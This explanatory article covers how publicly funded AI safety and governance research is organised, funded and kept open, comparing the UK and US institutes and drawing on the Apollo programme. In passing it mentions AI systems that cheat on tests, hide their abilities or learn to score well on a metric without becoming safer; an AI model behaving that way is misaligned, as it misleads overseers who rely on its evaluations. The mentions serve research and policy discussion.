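# Publicly funded AI safety and governance research: how programmes are organised and kept open

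## What publicly funded AI safety research is

Publicly funded AI safety research is work that governments pay for, wholly or in part, on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave as intended and on measuring and reducing the harm they could do. Government institutes do some of this work with their own scientists. Governments fund the rest through grants and contracts to universities, non-profit organisations and companies. A public programme is a set of such projects with common goals and terms. The first government institute devoted to AI safety research opened in the United Kingdom in November 2023, and several other governments followed within a year.

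Much of these institutes' work is measurement. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, compared the hacking skills of open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap is roughly the warning time that defenders get, because a company can switch off a dangerous feature on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

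Other safety researchers try to change how systems behave. The Alignment Project, a grant fund that AISI leads, pays for work of this sort.

AI governance research is work on the rules, institutions and checking methods by which societies direct AI. A good deal of it is technical, such as looking for ways to verify that the parties to an agreement are keeping to it. One publicly funded project is a shared guide to testing. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* records that government institutes from several countries met in Seoul to work on common practice for evaluating advanced AI, and that they put the resulting document online. If two governments test the same model in different ways and get different scores, neither can rely on the other's result, and any rule that depends on test scores will mean different things in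 different countries. This work overlaps with safety research. Building a test of hacking skill is safety research, while working out who should run the test and who should see the score before a model goes on sale is governance research.

### Four meanings of "open"

People may call a research programme open for any of four reasons: it publishes its results; it releases its code and data, so that others can rerun the work and build on it; anyone can apply for the money or join the project; or outsiders can see how the people in charge make decisions, such as which topics to fund and which findings to hold back. "Open research" properly covers results and, where possible, code and data, but not participation or decision-making. A programme can easily have one kind of openness without the others.

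When AISI's first grant scheme opened for applications in October 2024, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, presented it as part of an approach to AI safety "for the global public good". But only UK-based organisations could apply, though they could bring in foreign partners, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. Five months later AISI launched a second scheme, the Challenge Fund, which also invites applications from universities and non-profits in other countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. Under either rule on applicants, funded research can end in a confidential report or in a free paper with all its code attached.

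In the United States, outsiders can help to write the government's methods for testing AI but cannot read its latest test results. The government's AI testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring "uplift", which is how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. The centre has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November. Congress had begun asking in August why the centre no longer published reports on how safely particular systems performed.

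Governments can keep their decision-making closed even on matters of public safety. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most capable AI models but did not release it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Even if every company published its scores under that framework, readers would not know why officials chose those tests or what score counts as a failure.

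The developer of an AI model can release some of its parts, such as code or data, and withhold others. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reviews the competing definitions of open source AI. The most influential comes from the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source for software. Under it, anyone may use the system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it. It requires "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data, but not the data itself. Developers of many well-known models release less than that. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, published the weights (the trained numerical parameters) and the training methods of its R1 model but not the data. Critics use the term "open-washing" when a developer takes credit for openness while withholding the parts that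 outsiders would need for real scrutiny.

Smith and colleagues also ran a workshop with people from universities, companies, government and non-profits. The participants agreed that openness was desirable but disagreed about most of its implications, including whether it is a goal in itself or a means to something else, and whether it should be mandatory or depend on conditions. They were discussing models and software, not research grants, but the question of conditions applies to grants too, since some safety findings could help an attacker.

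### Public goods, dual use and spillover

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and when it is hard to exclude people who have not paid. A published method for catching an AI system that cheats on its tests meets both conditions. A laboratory in Nairobi can use it without taking anything from a laboratory in Toronto, and once the paper is online nobody can make either of them pay. If the method is kept secret, it meets only the first condition, because its owner decides who gets it. The main reason for taxpayers to fund the work is that everyone can use the results, so a programme that cannot publish loses much of its case for public money.

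One complication is that some findings are dual-use, meaning they help people cause harm as well as prevent it. For example, AISI ran large experiments on what makes conversational AI persuasive and published them in the journal *Science*. The experiments indicated that extra training and well-chosen instructions increase a model's persuasive power more than making the model larger does. A regulator could use that finding to spot manipulation, but a propagandist could also use it to decide where to spend money.

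The other complication is capability spillover, which occurs when safety research also makes AI systems more powerful. The standard example is training from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it in the 2010s to get systems to do what people want. Because it worked, it became one of the techniques that turned raw language models into products with very high sales. Spillover can happen even if nobody who reads the research has malicious intent, because a more obedient system is also more useful.

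### Who pays, and what they want

Governments, philanthropic foundations and AI companies all fund this research. Governments usually want work that serves a public task they have already defined, and regular proof of progress. AISI's Challenge Fund is typical. Proposals must fit the institute's remit and describe research that would not happen without the grant. Winners attend progress meetings and are paid monthly in arrears as they report on milestones. Foundations usually want progress on a problem their donors have chosen, and they can back unproven ideas early because they answer to neither voters nor shareholders. AI companies usually want findings they can use in their own products, or evidence that those products are safe, and they often keep a say over what outsiders may study and publish.

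The company's interest worries people most. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce themselves or commission from vendors they choose. This is overstated, since AISI, a government body, produced the comparison of hacking skills. But there are few public testers, and they generally need a company's cooperation to study its closed models in depth.

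Some programmes draw on more than one of the three funding sources. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation, the main American funder of university science outside medicine, ran a grant programme on the safety of machine-learning systems with Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving.

### From "safety" to "security"

A US federal research plan of October 2016 listed the safety and security of AI systems among its seven strategies, but governments had no organisation whose job was to do the work. The UK created one, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. Thian, in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, calls it the world's first with public backing. The United States announced its own the same month. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists seven jurisdictions with similar bodies by October 2024: the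 UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. Their jobs differed. Japan's institute ran evaluations and helped to develop standards, while the EU's AI Office also worked on regulation. On 21 November 2024, bodies from these seven and from Australia, Kenya and South Korea met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose founding text is the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

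The word "safety" then began to disappear. On 14 February 2025 the UK's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle said its work "won't change", but the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gave the institute a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the interior ministry, and a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Critics considered the defence link the most important change. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute saw it as a sign that the government was turning towards using advanced AI in defence and national security.

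Kyle's claim holds up fairly well for the core of the work. A written statement to Parliament ten days later (reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2025) warned that risks may come from the models themselves, the traditional concern of safety researchers, as well as from people who misuse them. The same statement promised to share the institute's research "with our allies", a narrower promise than sharing it with everyone. AISI has still continued to publish, and the hacking and persuasion studies both appeared under the new name.

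The American change went deeper. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or US CAISI (the "US" distinguishes it from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which has the same initials). Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre would be industry's main point of contact in government. It would test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, assess rival countries' AI systems, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a move from long-term risk and public accountability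 towards speed and global competitiveness. The centre's five focus areas, which NIST (2026) listed in a March 2026 presentation, fit that reading. They included the spread of AI through the US economy and competition with China, and the closest to safety was "secure deployment".

In December 2025, the international network then became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

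In 2026 the American centre changed its name a second time, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". US CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and Reuters was using the new name by 12 October, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA staff hurrying to apply the order to their communications and digital systems. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

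An institute's name is therefore a poor guide to how open it is. The British institute dropped "safety" from its name and kept publishing. The American centre kept the same written tasks when it was renamed a second time, but those tasks did not require it to publish, so its reports could stop without a change to its mission. Any government that pays for this research has to decide how to organise the work, from choosing the topics and researchers to stopping a project that fails, and how to keep the results open when a minister, a company or a security agency would prefer them closed.

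## The case for large public funding

The case for large public funding of AI safety research rests on four premises. Knowledge of how to make AI systems safe is a public good. Companies underfund this research because each pays the full cost of its own work but gets only part of the benefit. Companies also have a conflict of interest when they study their own products, since a bad result can delay a launch. Governments can fund research on a large scale and give the results to everyone. People who make this case tend to ask for billions of dollars.

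### Why companies pay for too little

Suppose that ten companies develop advanced AI, and that a method for catching models that hide their abilities would cost $30 million to invent. Each developer that used the method would gain $10 million. No developer will pay for the method alone, because it would spend $30 million to gain $10 million. But if somebody invents the method and publishes it, the ten developers gain $100 million in total, and the world is $70 million better off after the cost. If one developer invents the method and keeps it to itself, the total gain is only $10 million, and the world is $20 million worse off than without the method.

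More generally, let *n* be the number of developers, *b* the gain to each and *c* the cost of the research. A developer acting alone pays only when *b* is at least *c*, but the research is worth doing whenever *n* × *b* is at least *c*. Public money does the most good when the research costs more than any one developer would gain but less than all of them would gain together. In the example, that is a cost between 10 and 100.

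The developers could close the gap themselves by splitting the bill at 3 each, which would leave each of them 7 ahead. But a developer that refuses to pay can still read the published method and come out 10 ahead, so each has a reason to wait for the others. The inventor could instead sell the method to all nine developers at a little under 10 each, which would more than cover the cost without public money. But a buyer can hardly judge a research method without learning how it works, and after that it no longer needs to pay. A government could also order companies to publish their discoveries. That would spread existing results at little expense, but a company that expects to give its findings away has less reason to look for new ones.

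The case for public funding therefore depends on openness. A government that pays 30 for the method and then restricts it to one laboratory makes the same bad purchase that every company declined. The government breaks even once three developers have the method, and its return grows with each additional developer.

This example leaves out everyone who does not build AI. If a model helps somebody attack a hospital's computers, most of the harm falls on the hospital and its patients. Suppose that one careless developer is likely to release such a model, and that its use of the method would save outsiders 40. The method is then worth 50 even if only that developer uses it, which is more than it cost. So a government can sometimes justify secret safety research, much as it justifies secret defence research, but it has to name the harm and show that the people who could prevent it will get the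 result. This argument is much narrower than the one for a large general programme, and it does not support paying for results that nobody uses.

A finance minister may also object that if only two of the ten developers are in the country that pays, 80 of the 100 goes to companies abroad. Each government then has the same reason to wait for others to pay that each company had. This is one reason for proposing joint international laboratories that governments fund together.

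Companies' conflict of interest is a separate argument for public funding, and it would hold even if they spent generously on safety. *Independent AGI Safety Companies*, a short proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that much safety research happens inside the organisations racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and that commercial pressure there can push staff to compromise. It proposes that governments fund separate companies that would develop and certify safeguards but could not build AGI themselves.

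The worry is strongest for testing, because a developer profits from a clean report whether or not it is accurate. It is weaker for research on making models follow instructions, since customers want that too. Governments also have interests of their own. US CAISI is independent of any one company, but its orders to resist foreign regulation of American technology give it a stake in the industry's success.

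### How the proposal developed

*Accelerating AI* (McGinnis, 2010), by a law professor at Northwestern University, was one of the earliest calls for public money. It argued that the United States should support civilian research into "friendly AI", meaning AI that would not decide on its own to harm people.

McGinnis arrived at grants mostly by ruling out the alternatives. A ban on dangerous AI would need a treaty that nobody could verify, because AI research "can be done in a garage", whereas building a nuclear weapon takes large facilities. No government could define friendly AI well enough to judge a prize or to write a list of requirements for researchers to meet. McGinnis therefore recommended the model of the National Institutes of Health, which fund American medical research. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would read proposals and pick those that both advanced AI and came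 with safeguards. The programme would be "quite modest and inexpensive" at first and would grow if it worked.

The most capable AI now comes from companies that spend billions of dollars a year, so the picture of AI built in a garage is out of date. The point about prizes has held up better, because researchers still disagree about what would count as a solution. Unlike the public-goods argument, McGinnis's case for grants was that they would give friendly AI a head start in computing power, so that people could use it to guard against less friendly kinds. McGinnis set no rule on publication, so the plan favours open research only because peer-reviewed civilian science is normally published in journals.

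For the next decade, writers discussed public funding as one of many possible responses to the risk, alongside regulation, confining AI systems, building systems that only answer questions, and teaching machines human values. Law & Liberty's *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence* repeated the call for friendly-AI grants and recommended green cards for foreign computer scientists.

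In May 2023 Samuel Hammond proposed something far larger, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb in secret during the Second World War, at a cost that Hammond put at $24 billion in today's money. Hammond's project would need "several billion dollars" and would compel the leading AI companies to take part. It would sort their work into three tiers:

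- Companies could carry on with low-risk research, including nearly all existing products, as before.
- For medium-risk research, such as models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4 (OpenAI's best model at the time), they would disclose their plans in confidence, accept outside audits and keep the model's weights private.
- They could do the riskiest training runs only in government data centres with an "air gap", meaning no connection to outside networks.

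Some of those data centres would be top secret, while academics would use others to study the inner workings of large models. Hammond saw a "basic market failure" in that few researchers had unrestricted access to such models and even fewer had the computing power to test them thoroughly.

The public-goods argument fits the academic data centres well, but the secret ones need a different justification. Hammond proposed that the government use them to train models far more powerful than companies could yet afford, including some that might be dangerous, to learn years in advance what such models can do. The government would also deliberately train models to misbehave, which Hammond considered too risky for a private company. The early warning from this work would justify the secret data centres only if it reached people who could act on it.

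The best-known call for money came from AI researchers. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Because they asked for a share of budgets, safety spending would grow with the industry. Their co-authors included scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing and at North American and European universities. *Science* published the final version in May 2024. The call did not depend on open publication or secure facilities.

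A more recent proposal comes from a member of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* suggests paying for AI systems to do safety research in bulk. A team might first receive $5 million for a year, including $3 million for computing. It would have to show that spending more on its method produced more safety, using a measure agreed in advance with the funder. If it succeeded, it would receive about $14 million, and after another success about $108 million. Because the money is meant to benefit the public, the team must in every case publish enough detail for others to repeat the work. The post addresses funders in general, but a government could adopt the same scheme.

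Even this proposal does not support openness in every case. One of its suggested topics is getting AI systems to do conceptual research on alignment, the basic thinking about how to give an AI system the right aims. The post warns that progress there might also make AI more capable, and advises recipients to be "more careful" about publishing it. *Independent AGI Safety Companies* tries to set the limits in advance. Its companies would share safety methods across borders but not disclose sensitive code for building AGI. That rule is not workable where safety methods are also capability methods, as they often are.

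### What funders spend now

In October 2026 the UK government announced a funding package of around £600 million, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). Only a fifth of it is plainly for AI safety research. That part is an extra £120 million for AISI to test new AI systems and develop technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

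Most of the rest pays for using AI or building up the British AI industry. A biosecurity initiative gets £165 million, of which £100 million is for a new laboratory. The first tasks listed in the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) are spotting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. This work could limit the damage if somebody used AI to help make a pathogen, but it would not make any AI system safer. Another £130 million goes to two cyber-defence projects, and smaller sums go to British AI companies, a chip design academy and regional mayors.

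AISI already had £240 million from the government's June 2025 spending review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. This was part of £2 billion for AI, which, according to Highways Magazine, covers the financial years 2026–27 to 2029–30. The new money brings the institute's total to £360 million, or about $480 million.

The United States has a much larger public programme for AI research, but not for AI safety. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion of federal commitments to it (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). The White House listed 18 challenges, including childhood cancer, the power grid and the faster design of nuclear weapon components, but none is about making AI systems safe.

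The $5 billion is also hard to compare with a research budget, because it covers datasets and facilities as well as grants. The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) listed the main federal contributions: over $250 million from the Energy Department for research awards, over $1.5 billion from the Defense Department across two years, and over $100 million from NASA across several years. These total less than $2 billion. In October the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) announced 12 further projects worth $159 million, including a simulation of a fusion device and an AI system for running particle accelerators.

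Philanthropists spend more on AI safety than most descriptions of the field suggest. The *AI safety funder bulletin* collects estimates for 11 funders, many of them the compiler's best guesses. Coefficient Giving, the largest, gave about $400 million in 2025 and may give $1 billion in 2026. The estimates total roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. These totals include some spending on things other than research, and they count some money twice where one funder passes it to another.

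Reuters reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in 2025. That figure covers the whole business, so it is only an upper limit on what the company spent on safety.

The table gives these sums in US dollars, with pounds converted at the rate Reuters used in October 2026 ($1 = £0.7472).

| Funder or programme | Sum | Date or period | What it pays for | Source |
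|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, spending review | $321 million | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | AI safety research and testing | Civil Service World |
| AISI, extra money | $161 million | Announced October 2026 | AI safety research and testing | HM Treasury |
| UK biosecurity initiative | $221 million | Announced October 2026 | AI and other defences against disease | HM Treasury |
| UK cyber-defence projects | $174 million | Announced October 2026 | AI tools for finding and stopping attacks | Reuters |
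| US Genesis Mission | Over $5 billion | Announced July 2026 | AI for science, not AI safety | White House |
| Philanthropic funders | About $550 million | 2025 | AI safety grants of all kinds | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Philanthropic funders | About $1.8 billion | 2026, expected | AI safety grants of all kinds | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Anthropic | Over $12 billion | 2025 | The whole company | Reuters |

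In 2025, Coefficient Giving alone gave more than four-fifths as much as the UK has promised AISI in total. This weakens the argument that public funding is needed because only governments will pay. *Independent AGI Safety Companies* estimated combined public and philanthropic safety funding at no more than the low hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and asked for $1–3 billion. Philanthropy alone may now reach the lower half of that range.

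Philanthropic money for the field comes from very few donors. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz supply most of Coefficient Giving's funds, and the OpenAI Foundation, which may give $250 million in 2026, owns a large stake in OpenAI. If one couple changed their minds, or one company's shares fell, much of the field's income could disappear. Public money would spread that risk, although governments can also withdraw their support.

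Public spending on AI safety is still small compared with the third of AI research budgets that Bengio and colleagues called for. If the Genesis Mission counts as an AI research budget, a third of it would be about $1.7 billion, more than three times everything the UK has promised AISI.

### Objections to public funding

Some critics object to public funding because safety research can also make models more capable. The worked example shows how much of this capability spillover a programme can tolerate. Suppose that each developer's use of the published method also harms the public by an amount *r* through this spillover. The net gain from publishing is then 10 × (10 − *r*) − 30, which is positive as long as *r* is below 7. When *r* is higher than that, restricting the method to one company does not help, because the method was not worth 30 to one company even without the spillover. It is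 better to fund a different project.

The practical reply to the spillover objection is to choose topics carefully. The $100 million grants proposal favours research on AI systems that watch other AI systems for bad behaviour, where better results translate fairly directly into safety. The post defends the riskier conceptual research partly on the grounds that somebody will have to do it anyway, since most AI companies plan to automate their alignment research. That defence is weak, because it applies to nearly any dangerous research, and doing the work sooner leaves less time to prepare. Some supporters of public funding do not mind the spillover. McGinnis wanted friendly AI to be more powerful than its rivals, and Hammond wanted the government to build stronger models than the market would.

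Public money might also displace private money when a result is valuable enough for one company to buy by itself. That is not the case in the example, where no company would have paid. But if the method were worth 40 to a single developer, that developer would pay the 30, and a public grant would only save it the expense. AISI's Challenge Fund therefore has good reason to require that the research would not happen without the grant, though applicants have every incentive to claim this. Hammond worried about crowding out independent safety organisations, and suggested giving them a large say in the project's priorities or hiring them to run it.

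Public money can also displace other public money. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that the Genesis Mission's funds would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding was due to fall in 2027. A safety programme financed the same way could take money from university computer science, where many future safety researchers train.

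The shortage of qualified people is harder to answer. If the number of good safety researchers is fixed, more money mainly raises their salaries. *Independent AGI Safety Companies* concedes that AI companies recruit the best candidates heavily. Still, a government can compete for them. A photo caption in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, Malaysia, 2026), a reprinted *New York Times* article, describes AISI as "staffed by alumni from OpenAI and Google". Hiring from companies does not increase the supply of researchers, but it moves them to a place where they can study any company's models and are freer to publish. The green cards that Law & Liberty recommended would increase the supply in the United States, mostly by drawing researchers from other countries.

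The $100 million grants are a more radical answer, because most of the money would buy work from AI systems instead of people. In the final stage, $100 million of the $108 million would go to scaling up the automated research. The systems could learn to score well on the agreed measure without making anything safer, in which case, according to the post, the funder should stop. One commenter objected that separate teams, each trying to raise its own score, would learn little from one another. The commenter preferred open collaboration between universities, companies and independent researchers, which is easier when teams publish as they go, not only at the end.

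Governments can move quickly on AI funding once they decide to act, despite their reputation for being too slow for a field that changes every few months. McGinnis proposed federal grants for safe AI in 2010, and the National Science Foundation's joint programme with Open Philanthropy came 13 years later, but the delay was mostly in deciding to act. Hammond thought that ordinary procedure, with its rounds of consultation between agencies, would take too long. After President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, however, the Energy Department took only eight months to select its first 278 projects, and by October 2026 the total was 297. AISI's extra £120 million came 16 months after a settlement that was supposed to cover its budget until 2030. Both programmes had strong backing from ministers or the president, and a safety programme without it would probably move more slowly.

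Finally, companies hold the best models, and outsiders cannot fully study a model they can only use as customers. Hammond proposed that the government train its own. That seemed affordable in 2023, when Hammond's highest estimate for training GPT-4 was $200 million. It looks much less affordable now that Anthropic spends about 25 times as much in one year as the UK has promised AISI in total. A government that cannot match such spending has to negotiate for access. The UK's new biosecurity laboratory, for example, will get access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, along with up to £200 million in company credits and computing.

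Much research can go ahead without an access agreement with an AI company. Any university with enough computing power can study the internals of open-weight models, the best of which were only months behind closed models in AISI's tests of hacking skill. The findings may not hold for the newest closed models, and checking that requires either the companies' permission or a law that compels them to give access.

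## What the space programmes show

People who want a large public programme for AI often cite the American space programme, which used public money to put people on the Moon and published much of what it found there. The programme began in competition with the Soviet Union, which launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Congress responded in July 1958 by creating the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA).

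### A civilian agency with a duty to publish

The *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* made a civilian agency, NASA, responsible for US space activities. Weapons, military operations and defence research stayed with the Department of Defense, and the president settled disputes over which agency should run a project.

The National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 required the head of NASA to provide for "the widest practicable and appropriate dissemination of information" about the agency's work and results. The public could inspect NASA's information unless another law protected it or officials had classified it. Nothing in the act allowed NASA to withhold information from the responsible committees of Congress. During the Manhattan Project, by contrast, the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking about the bomb or visiting the sites, and congressional leaders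 gave the project nearly unrestricted funding while knowing almost nothing about it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*.

The words "practicable and appropriate" give NASA's head a lot of discretion, and the act sets no deadline for publication. But the act does make publication part of the agency's job, and US CAISI has no comparable duty. Congress kept the act when it reorganised the country's space laws in 2010, and it is now part of the U.S. Code's *National Aeronautics and Space Act*.

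### Where Apollo's money went

In May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person in space, President Kennedy called for an American landing on the Moon within the decade. The Apollo programme cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 money, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. The Congressional Research Service uses a narrower total of $19.4 billion. In 1966, the peak year, Apollo took 2.2% of federal spending and 0.4% of the country's economic output. The figures of more than 4% of the budget that people sometimes quote are for all of NASA.

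Most of NASA's money went to companies. *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976) breaks down the $5.0 billion of contracts and grants that the agency awarded in the 1966 fiscal year. Businesses received 81.2%, other federal agencies 10.2%, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA, 4.6%. Universities and other educational institutions received 3.0%. These figures cover all of NASA's programmes but exclude the pay of its own staff. For Apollo alone, the Planetary Society counts $5.2 billion for facilities, salaries and overheads, a fifth of the programme's total. In 1966 NASA's head, James Webb, spoke of an enterprise of some 420,000 people, but only 34,000 of them were civil servants, according to the political scientist W. Henry Lambright.

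NASA's field centres, its own laboratories and test sites, did the early design of each major project, wrote specifications for contractors and supervised their work. Industry did all the manufacturing. The centres kept detailed design and assembly for only a few advanced subsystems, mainly to keep their engineers skilled enough to direct the contractors. A customer that had never designed spacecraft would have struggled to judge a contractor's design. The same reasoning supports AISI's practice of hiring researchers from AI companies.

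NASA changed how it paid contractors as the programme matured. In 1961, 83% of its business by value was under contracts that repaid a company's costs and added a fixed fee, which was the same however well the company worked. By 1968, more than half of the value was in incentive contracts, which pay a company more for meeting targets on cost, timing or performance. These contracts need targets that both sides can measure, such as the weight of a part or the thrust of an engine, and AI safety research has few such targets.

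Universities received little of the money but were important because NASA relied on outside scientists for most of the experiments it flew. From 1960, NASA's policy was to fund basic research that would develop space science, but not science in general, and to commit money for several years at a time so that research groups could plan. American Spacecraft reproduces a history of NASA's science programme that includes this policy.

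### Sharing the Moon rocks

Research on the lunar samples was open to scientists abroad, even though the programme that collected them was a race. Apollo 11 returned in July 1969 with 48 pounds (22 kg) of rock and soil. NASA lent about a third of it to 142 principal investigators, the scientists leading individual studies. The American ambassador reported that 106 of them worked in the United States and 36 in eight other countries, in the United Nations' *Information Furnished in Conformity with Article XI of the Treaty* (1969).

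To borrow a sample, each investigator or a representative had to collect it in person in Houston, after NASA's scientific and security officials had approved a plan for guarding it. Investigators had to return whatever remained after their experiments. One of them, John Wood, recalls having a small safe bolted to the laboratory's concrete floor. Wood's paperwork also included a NASA research grant, so a scientist who won access to the rocks did not have to look for money elsewhere.

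NASA also controlled when the results came out. Its contracts required investigators to hold their findings for a joint conference, to prevent a scramble to publish first. This went against normal scientific practice, but scientists accepted it because the samples were unique and they saw value in discussing the results together, according to the NASA history *Where No Man Has Gone Before* (Apollo Explorer online edition). Not everyone complied. In November 1969 a newspaper reported that the chemist Harold Urey had told an audience in San Diego that the samples were 4.6 billion years old, which suited his own theory of the Moon's origin.

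NASA's *50 Years Ago* recounts that the conference opened on 5 January 1970 and that *Science* devoted its 30 January issue to the papers. The journal reviewed them in the usual way but much faster, and NASA agreed to pay the extra cost. The results were public less than five months after the scientists received the rocks. The delay did little harm because it applied to all the investigators and had a definite end. NASA could impose it because nobody else had Moon rocks. In AI, the companies that own the leading models can impose similar delays on researchers.

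NASA kept sharing its lunar samples for decades, and by 2019 it had sent about 50,000 of them to 500 laboratories in more than 15 countries, according to Science News' *How NASA has kept Apollo moon rocks safe from contamination*. In January 1971, it also agreed to exchange samples with a rival, the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and the two confirmed the deal that March in NASA's *U.S.-Soviet Agreement* (1971). For one Soviet consignment, a member of the academy handed the samples, packed in nested containers, to an American embassy official in Moscow, and a courier carried them to Houston by hand (Caltech, 1976).

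Rocks were easy to share because knowing their age is of no use in missile design. The two sides kept rocket engines and guidance systems secret because the same technology could be used in missiles, but they cooperated on some other engineering. According to NASA, the agency proposed a common docking system at the January talks so that American and Soviet spacecraft could join in orbit. Each side needed to know the shape of the other's connector, but not how the other's rockets worked. Rival AI developers might similarly share a test for dangerous behaviour, provided the test did not also show them how to produce that behaviour.

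### How Congress narrowed the openness

In the 1990s American companies launched some of their satellites on Chinese rockets. After several launches failed, engineers from the manufacturers Loral and Hughes helped work out why, and members of Congress feared that the advice would improve China's missiles. A 1998 law therefore moved satellites and their parts onto the munitions list, the State Department's list of controlled military goods, from March 1999. The change covered scientific satellites as well as commercial ones.

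Universities had trouble with the definition of an export, which includes giving controlled technical details to a foreign citizen, even in an American laboratory. A physics department could still publish what its satellite discovered, because the rules exempted fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. But participation in space science became more restricted. A doctoral student from India or China might need a licence before helping to build the instrument, and a professor who misread the rules risked prosecution. A cautious research group could wait for the licence or keep foreign students away from the hardware.

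The State Department eased the rules in 2002 for university work with partners in allied countries. Congress allowed a broader change in 2013. Most commercial and scientific satellites returned to the Commerce Department's lighter controls in November 2014, more than fifteen years after a law had moved them out, although a ban on exporting them to China remained.

A second restriction, the Wolf Amendment of 2011, bars NASA from spending government money on direct cooperation with the Chinese government or organisations affiliated with it unless Congress and the FBI clear the work, as the journalist Leonard David explains. The amendment does not automatically cover cooperation that includes several other countries.

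China's loans of Moon rocks show how the law works in practice. The Chang'e-5 mission brought back 1.7 kg in 2020, the first new samples in nearly 50 years, and in April 2025 China announced loans to seven institutions in six countries. Two were American, Brown and Stony Brook universities, even though Chinese researchers cannot borrow NASA's samples, Science (2025) reported. NASA had obtained an exemption to help arrange the loan, but its talks with China's space agency failed and the ban on NASA funding applied again, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Stony Brook Researcher Granted Access to Rare Lunar Samples*. Stony Brook paid for the research itself. In the other countries, public funders paid, according to *China is sharing priceless moon samples with international partners*. By contrast, NASA was able to exchange Moon rocks with the Soviet Union at the height of the Cold War.

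Congress has included the amendment in its annual spending laws since 2011, and it lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing it. The Senate's bill for the 2026 fiscal year again limited NASA's work with China, according to DaylightGov's *2026 Funding Bill for Commerce, Justice, and Science Agencies*. Some members want stricter enforcement. Senator Chuck Grassley and Representative John Moolenaar wrote to NASA to ask whether a Stanford paper with Chinese co-authors and acknowledged NASA funding had broken the law. If it had, the clause could affect ordinary academic papers as well as joint missions. China wants the law repealed. One of its space officials called it the source of the obstacle to cooperation, according to ABC News' *China calls on scientists of all nations to study lunar samples*.

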